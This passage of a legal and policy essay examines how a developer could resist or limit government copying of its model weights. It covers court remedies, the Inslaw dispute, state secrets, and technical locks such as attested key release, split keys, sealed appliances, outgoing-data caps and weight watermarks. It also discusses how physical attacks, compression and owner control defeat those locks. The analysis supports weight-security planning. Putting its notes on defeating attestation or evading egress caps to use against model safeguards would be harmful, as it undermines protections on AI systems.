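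To get an order blocking a transfer, even a developer with a good legal argument would have to persuade the judge that it faces harm that money can't repair and that the order would serve the public interest. To show harm, it could quote *Monsanto* on how an owner loses a trade secret once others may use it. The government would reply that giving a copy to a cleared agency does not make the model public. On the public interest, the government would cite *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because it gave great weight to what naval officers said they needed. A judge might well refuse to keep Model M from the NSA during a conflict but agree to keep it from a commercial rival.

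The order in which the developer sues also matters. Under U.S. Code section 1500, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the same plaintiff has a suit about it pending in another court. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this to suits based on substantially the same facts, even when the plaintiff asks each court for something different. A developer that first sued for a court order could be unable to claim money until that case ended, while the six-year limit on most money claims kept running. The Federal Circuit has let plaintiffs avoid the problem by filing the money claim first.

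A court order works best before the first transfer. After that, a court could order the Department to delete its extra copies, but someone would have to find them all. Deletion can also destroy the evidence for a money claim. For example, while 4DD and the government were negotiating over the excess copies of TETRA, an official had every copy in a test center deleted.

### The Inslaw dispute

Inslaw is the best-known case of a company claiming that the government shared its software among agencies and sent it abroad. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Inslaw Affair* (1992) is the official account most favorable to the company.

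Inslaw developed PROMIS, a program for tracking criminal cases, with money from the Justice Department in the 1970s. The original version was in the public domain. After the funding ended, Inslaw became a for-profit company in 1981 and made improvements that it said it paid for with its own money. In March 1982 the Department hired it for $10 million to install PROMIS in 94 federal prosecutors' offices. The two sides disputed who owned the improved version. The Department withheld at least $1.6 million in payments, and Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in February 1985.

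Inslaw had installed the improved version in the 20 largest offices, and the Department then copied it to 25 more. Inslaw found out in September 1985. A bankruptcy judge ruled that the Department had taken the software by "trickery, fraud and deceit", and a district judge agreed. In 1991 an appeals court threw out those rulings, mainly because it concluded that the bankruptcy court had no power over the dispute.

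By then Inslaw's owners were making much larger claims. They said that senior officials had conspired to steal PROMIS, and that copies had gone to the FBI, the CIA and the Drug Enforcement Administration. They also said that foreign intelligence services had received a version with a backdoor, so that American agencies could read those services' files.

The committee found strong evidence that the Department had wrongly taken the software. It reached no definite conclusion about the alleged wider conspiracy. Some witnesses had criminal associations, and one had recently been convicted on drug charges, though the committee said it had found support for a number of their claims. The Department had also resisted the inquiry, and some subpoenaed documents had gone missing. The committee wanted an independent counsel to take over. Thirteen Republican members signed a dissent.

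The Justice Department had meanwhile appointed Nicholas Bua, a retired federal judge, to investigate. *Report of Special Counsel Nicholas J. Bua to the Attorney General* (Bua, Greenwald and colleagues, 1993) rejected Inslaw's account, finding "no credible evidence" of a scheme to defraud the company or a conspiracy to steal from it, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. An earlier Senate subcommittee inquiry had also found no basis for the charges. Inslaw's supporters had some reason to doubt Bua's findings, because he answered to the department he was investigating.

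The Senate later asked the Court of Federal Claims whether the government owed Inslaw anything. In 1997 a judge concluded that it did not, because Inslaw had not proved that it owned the improvements it claimed. A review panel upheld the result the next year. This finding deserves the most weight on ownership because it followed a trial in a court with clear authority to consider the question. It also means that the copies in the 25 extra offices, whose existence nobody disputes, were probably lawful.

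The alleged copies abroad remain unproven, so the Inslaw case is weak evidence that the government passes companies' software to foreign intelligence services. It is better evidence of how hard such a claim is to settle, even after a company has had two sympathetic judges and a congressional committee with subpoena power. A developer would have the same ownership problem as Inslaw if it had trained part of its model with government money and kept poor records of which part.

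### When secrecy prevents a suit

Inslaw and 4DD at least learned of some copying. 4DD first estimated that the government owed it for 68 extra cores. After a limited investigation, the two sides settled on 168, and the government paid about $1.7 million. The figure of 290,334 came out only because 4DD sued and could demand documents. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, officials had tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence and misrepresenting their actions. The judge assumed that some of the missing evidence would have hurt the government's case and ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions.

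Those copies were for a health-records project. If the copying happened on classified networks, a developer would know about the first delivery of its weights but might only suspect what happened afterward. It might not be able to sue on that suspicion, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away people who believed that the government was intercepting their calls but couldn't show that it was.

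Even if the developer had evidence, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep out of court evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, however much the plaintiff needs it. The judge must dismiss the case if the developer can't prove its claim without the secret material, if the government can't present a valid defense without it, or if continuing would risk revealing it. A list of the agencies that hold Model M is the kind of fact the government would try to protect.

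Crater, a small company, faced this problem when it sued Lucent, a telecommunications manufacturer, over a device for connecting optical fibers under water. The Federal Circuit held in 2001 that section 1498 barred the patent claim because Lucent had used the technology in work for the government. The government then invoked the privilege over documents Crater wanted for its trade-secret and contract claims. In 2005 the court upheld the privilege but revived those claims, because the trial judge had dismissed them without first deciding whether Crater had any trade secrets. A developer should therefore prove what it can from its own files, including that the weights are a trade secret and what the Department promised, before the case turns to classified information.

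The privilege can also leave the government with whatever it already has. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute between two aircraft makers and the Navy over a canceled stealth plane, secrecy prevented the courts from judging the companies' main defense. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day they went to court. If a judge did that in a dispute over Model M, every copy would stay where it was and the developer would get nothing for it. Courts have refused since 1876 to hear suits about secret espionage agreements, so a developer that gave an intelligence agency its weights under one might have no case to bring.

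A suit is harder to dismiss when it depends on the text of an order. Whether a DPA order allows one copy or fifty is a question of law, and a judge can answer it without knowing where any copy is. The California court decided much of Anthropic's case on undisputed facts, even though the model was running on classified systems. The developer of Model M would have its best chance in court between receiving the order and delivering the file, when it still has the only copy and the weights' location is not yet secret.

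## Technical limits on copying

A developer that can't find out where Model M has gone can't ask a court to intervene, so it might try to lock the file instead. The argument's fifth premise is that such locks fail when the holder controls the machines or can force someone to hand over the keys. This is mostly true of the government as a whole, but much less true of the employees, contractors and allies who would handle the copies.

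### How long a copy takes

Copying Model M's one-terabyte file over a ten-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes. Even a 100-megabit office connection would take only about 22 hours (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds). Someone who can plug in a portable drive doesn't need the network, and a drive that writes one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes (10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁹ bytes per second = 1,000 seconds).

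Real files can take up less than one byte per parameter. The AI chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the file for the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes for about 2.78 trillion parameters. That is 0.56 bytes per parameter, because its developer, Moonshot AI, stores most of the weights as four-bit numbers. At the same number of bytes per parameter, Model M would take up 0.56 terabytes and cross the ten-gigabit link in seven and a half minutes.

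### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage. To run the model, though, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and an administrator can then usually copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. A developer could use it for Model M as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps the key.
2. The Defense Department starts a server in confidential mode. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has.
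3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed measurement of the software that has loaded. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
4. The developer's key server checks the attestation. If the chip is genuine and the software is a version the developer approved, it sends the key to the protected area.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside that area and runs the model. Users and administrators see only the answers.

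*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the hardware part of confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The system encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and the links between AI chips. The AI chips release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds.

This would stop an administrator at a cloud company from copying usable weights. It would also stop the Department from using a modified program to write the weights to a disk, because the program's measurement would change and the developer's server would withhold the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The bigger drawback is that an agency that wanted to retrain Model M on its own secrets would need the developer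 to approve the training software too.

Researchers disagree about how completely the chips protect the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's older H100 chips leave their own memory and the links between chips unprotected, and expected the next generation to encrypt both. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the newer chips still hold the weights unencrypted and only control which programs may read them. The Blackwell benchmarking paper calls the weights "protected" in the chip's memory, which fits either account. The difference matters only if someone can physically read the memory, which is hard because it sits in the same package as the processor.

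The older chips are a more immediate problem. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, uses chips from the same generation as the H100, so a developer probably couldn't count on full protection there. To get it, the developer would have to insist on newer machines before delivering the weights.

### When the holder owns the machine

Confidential computing is mainly for customers who rent a machine from a cloud company and don't want the company to see their data. In the case of Model M, the Department might own the machine, run the building and want to copy the weights.

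The protection is much weaker against someone who has physical possession of the server. In 2025, several university teams showed that physical access was enough to defeat the memory protection in recent Intel and AMD processors. At least one team also obtained keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations, which could let an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. Nvidia's check relies on attestations from both the main processor and the AI chip, so a weakness in the processor also weakens Nvidia's check. Intel and AMD generally don't promise that these features will prevent physical attacks.

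The survey describes recent work that ties the attestation to evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data center. This would help against a thief who uses stolen signing keys on a machine elsewhere, but it would do little against the Department, which would run the data center.

On a classified network, a server can't contact the developer for a key. Either the Department hosts the key server or the developer's cleared staff bring the key in, and in both cases the key ends up inside the Department's building. A developer could issue keys that must be renewed every month, but the Department is unlikely to accept a military system that a company can switch off in wartime. A theoretical ability to push updates was enough to sustain Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and a developer that held the only key would have far more control.

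### Splitting the key

The developer and the government could instead each hold part of the key, so that neither could unlock a machine alone.

Suppose the key K is a string of 256 bits. The developer picks another random string, A, and compares the two bit by bit to make a third string, B, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. It keeps A and gives B to the Department. The Department can learn nothing about K from B alone, because for every possible K there is some A that would have produced B. Anyone who has both A and B can repeat the comparison and recover K.

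A variant divides the key among three holders so that any two can reconstruct it. The developer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, K, and gives each holder one point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one holder learns nothing about K, but two points determine the line and therefore K. Real systems do this with whole numbers in a fixed range. The third holder could be a court officer or an official who works for Congress.

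The protection gained by splitting a key depends on who holds the parts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with unlocking keys that the government would split between two agencies. Both agencies were in the executive branch, so the split protected the public from a rogue official but not from the executive branch acting as a whole.

A split key may be most useful to a developer because it gives notice of each new installation. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't require that notice. If every new machine needs the developer's half of the key, someone has to request it each time. A developer that had agreed to one installation and received a second request could go to court before the second copy worked.

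Splitting a decryption key protects the weights only until the machine decrypts them. The complete weights are then in the machine's memory, and an owner who can read that memory can copy them without either half of the key. A split key must therefore be combined with confidential computing or a sealed machine.

### Sealed appliances

A sealed appliance is a server that the vendor builds and locks, then maintains on the customer's premises. The vendor loads the encrypted weights before closing the case. The customer sends questions and receives answers through one connection, but has no administrator account. If someone opens the case, sensors make the appliance erase its keys, leaving the weights unreadable. Banks have long protected their encryption keys with small devices that work this way. Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models on machines in their own data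 centers, protected by Nvidia's confidential computing.

An appliance gives a customer on a closed network nearly all the benefits of holding the weights, but the customer can't copy or freely modify them. It would suit the British agency that wants the model to keep working if communications are cut. It would also make a license for "one copy" unambiguous, because the parties could count appliances.

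The vendor has to be able to maintain the machine, however. On a classified site, its technicians would need clearances and the Department's permission to enter. Once the machine has processed classified questions, the Department normally wouldn't let the vendor take it away, so the contract should allow the vendor to erase the keys on site when the term ends.

A determined owner could still attack the appliance. The national laboratories have some of the world's best equipment for examining chips, and an agency with several appliances could destroy a few while learning to open one. But the government would have little reason to do this if it could order the vendor to provide the weights without the lock.

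### Ordering the developer to unlock the weights

If a DPA order demanded only "the weights", the developer could deliver an encrypted file and claim that it had complied. This would delay the government only briefly, because it could issue another order for the key under the same authority. It would argue that a company ordered to supply a working model has to supply whatever makes it work.

Courts have enforced demands for keys before. In 2013 the FBI got a court order that required Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over its encryption keys. The owner first supplied them as a printout in tiny type, and the judge held him in contempt. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its best arguments in time. The orders were based on surveillance laws, so the case doesn't settle what the DPA allows, but it gives a developer little reason to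 expect a judge to treat keys as exempt.

The developer would have a better argument if it had only ever sold the model in locked form, because an unlocked file would then arguably be a new product under Rozenshtein's test. The government would answer that removing a lock is not making a new product. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's passcode protection, but it dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided how far such compulsion can go. A developer that only has to send a key is in a weaker position than Apple, which would have had to write new code.

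Destroying the key wouldn't help either. The developer keeps its own working copy of the weights to serve its other customers, so the government could order an unencrypted copy. This is the main reason the fifth premise holds against the government.

### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data limits how fast information can leave where the weights are stored. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The cap works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

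*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for enforcing the cap on outgoing data in hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. Engineers set the cap according to the size of the model, and can save capacity by moving data-heavy systems inside the protected area. The standard also recommends watching for weights hidden in ordinary-looking output.

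Suppose the Department allowed 100 kilobytes per second to leave the room that holds Model M. At six characters a word, that is about 17,000 words per second, enough for about 4,000 people to read answers at the same time. At that rate, the time needed to remove the weights depends on how much a thief can compress them.

| Size of Model M's file | Ten-gigabit link | Cap of 100 kilobytes per second |
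|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (one byte per parameter) | 13 minutes | 116 days |
| 0.56 terabytes (Kimi K3's density) | 7.5 minutes | 65 days |
| 0.125 terabytes (one bit per parameter) | 100 seconds | 14 days |

The last row is plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a model can be compressed to about one bit per parameter if the thief can retrain it to repair the damage. A defender should therefore base the cap on the size of the compressed file. The model's text output also compresses well, so the cap can be tighter. In the strictest arrangement that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes, the most capable model only uses a limited number of bits to answer questions from a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model writes the full text.

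Caps protect well against hackers and against an employee who tries to send the file out over the network, but poorly against the owner of the building, who controls the device that enforces the cap and can unplug it. An employee with a portable drive can copy the file in 17 minutes, so a cap is useful only with strict rules about what people can carry in and connect. A cap also doesn't affect copying inside the protected area, where the office could put Model M on fifty servers. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second still lets out about 8.6 gigabytes of text a day, or 1.4 billion words, which is plenty for distillation.

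### Marks that identify the recipient

A developer can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file reveals where it came from.

To make a leaked copy traceable, the developer could pick 10,000 of Model M's trillion weights and raise or lower each by a tiny amount, following a secret random pattern. The Defense Department's copy would get one pattern and a British copy another. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. If a copy later turns up, the developer can compare it with the original and count how many changes match each pattern to identify whose copy it was.

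A copy with a different pattern would match about 5,000 of the 10,000 marks by chance, typically give or take 50. If retraining had randomized 8,000 of a leaked copy's marks, the copy would still match about 6,000 (the 2,000 intact marks plus about half of the randomized ones). That is 1,000 more than chance, or 20 times the typical variation. Marks can therefore survive considerable damage, although heavy compression might erase them, and someone with two differently marked copies can compare them to find some of the marks.

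The main weakness of marking weights is that copies of a copy carry the same mark. If the developer marked only the file it delivered, and the Department made copies for the NSA, the Treasury and the FBI, a leak from any of them would point to the Department. To trace the leak further, the Department would have to mark each copy itself and keep a register. It has reason to do this, since it would want to know which office leaked, but it has no reason to share the register with the developer.

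A developer could instead train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The developer could then identify the model through an interface without seeing the weights. This would be risky in a military system, because a hidden response looks like a backdoor, so the contract should disclose any such mark.

Identifying marks in model weights don't prevent copying, but they deter people who know a copy could be traced to them. After a leak, they also give the developer evidence against a contractor that misused the weights. They don't help when a copy stays on a classified network, because the developer will never see it.

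### Whom the locks still bind

The best reply to the fifth premise is that most of the people who could copy Model M are not "the government" in the relevant sense. An administrator at a cloud company can't issue a DPA order. If the weights stay encrypted outside the protected area, neither he nor his employer can take a usable copy, which matters a great deal if the employer is a competitor. The Department also has its own reason to insist on these protections, because a foreign spy working for a contractor could steal any copy the contractor can read.

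Locks could also support allies' promises. If Britain's copy needed a key from an American server each time it started, Britain could not give France a working copy without American help, and Washington could end the arrangement by withholding the key. British specialists with access to the machine might still defeat the protection, and Britain has its own powers over companies. In 2025 it reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew that encryption feature from British users. The larger difficulty is that an ally would want its own copy partly so that Washington could not cut it off.

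A lock affects how copying happens even when the Department is the one making the copies. Without a lock, an office can copy the weights in 13 minutes and need not tell anyone. With one, an official has to order the developer to provide the key or assign specialists to break into the machine. Either step leaves a record of decisions, and the developer can challenge an order in court. A government willing to issue the order will probably get its copies. But offices would make many copies because copying was convenient, and a lock would prevent a lot of those.

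This benefit depends on the developer preparing early. A developer has 10 or 15 working days to answer a priority order, which is not enough time to design a sealed appliance and get it approved for use on a classified site. A developer that already ships its model in locked form would be ready, and could also claim that the lock is part of its regular terms.

| Measure | When it must be in place | Who could remove or defeat it later |
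|---|---|---|
| Key release to approved machines | Before delivery, since the file has to arrive encrypted | The developer, if ordered to; an owner able to break the hardware protection |
| Split keys | Before delivery, with the holders already chosen | Enough of the holders together; the government, by ordering the developer to provide its share |
| Sealed appliance | Before delivery | The vendor, if ordered to; a well-equipped owner |
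| Cap on outgoing data | Before anyone outside the protected area has a copy | Whoever runs the data center |
| Recipient marks | Before each copy goes out | Someone who retrains or compresses the copy heavily enough, or compares several copies |

### Computing power as a limit

A copy of Model M is useful only to someone who can run it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds the weights controls the capability without depending on the vendor's policies. This argument leaves out the machines, which an agency still has to buy, power and staff.

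Kimi K3 is a good public guide to what this takes. It is nearly three times the size of Model M, and Moonshot AI's own results, published in *Kimi K3*, put it close to the leading American models on many tests. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators (AI chips), and they conclude that possessing weights is necessary but not sufficient.

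However, 64 chips is a recommendation for efficiency, not a minimum. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that the model runs more efficiently on a larger group of chips with fast connections between them. A holder willing to serve fewer users or pay more for each answer can use far fewer chips.

| Hardware | Reported result with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 16 Nvidia GB300 chips | 118 tokens (word fragments) per second for one user; 370 with a small helper model that drafts ahead |
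| 8 AMD MI355X chips | Completes a standard set of 1,319 school math problems; no speed given |
| 16 older Nvidia H200 chips | About 17 tokens per second |

The GB300 figures come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. AMD published the result for its own chips, and one user reported the H200 figure in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Even 17 tokens per second is faster than most people read. Hyperstack advertises machines that can run the model at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

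That price would exclude a hobbyist or a small firm, but none of the recipients the Department is likely to choose. The national laboratories already have the machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build its own facilities for running open or licensed models on sensitive government work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They point out that Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain could run a model like Model M, though it would struggle to train one.

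Computing power limits how many copies can run at once much better than it limits how many exist. Like aluminum in the 1950s, chips on classified networks are scarce, and a chip running Model M for the Treasury can't run it for the FBI at the same time. Congress funds the chips, so it could limit the number of running copies through agency budgets without passing a law about weights. But an idle copy on a drive costs almost nothing to keep, and a thief would want it as much as a running one.

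Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model, but only to a point. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), reducing the precision of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, cut its weights from 50.2 to 19.1 gibibytes, and a single desktop machine could run it. Model M starts at one byte per parameter, so four-bit weights would only about halve its size. An eight-chip AMD server could then hold three copies with memory left over to run them, but a desktop machine could not hold one. One bit per parameter would shrink the weights to 125 gigabytes, but that figure assumes a thief who retrains the model afterwards, and it doesn't show that the model would run well at that size.

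A bigger gap is that the locks on Model M's weights would not apply to a smaller model distilled from it. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that has 14 billion parameters and takes up 27.5 gibibytes. The original has 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many. The distilled version is much weaker overall, but an office that only wanted Model M's skill at sorting reports or spotting suspicious code might get enough of it from a model that runs on a desktop computer.

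The hardware limit also weakens over time. According to vLLM, Kimi K3 needs at least 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, but it fits on eight of the newer B300s. An office that can't afford to run Model M this year can keep the file until it can afford to.
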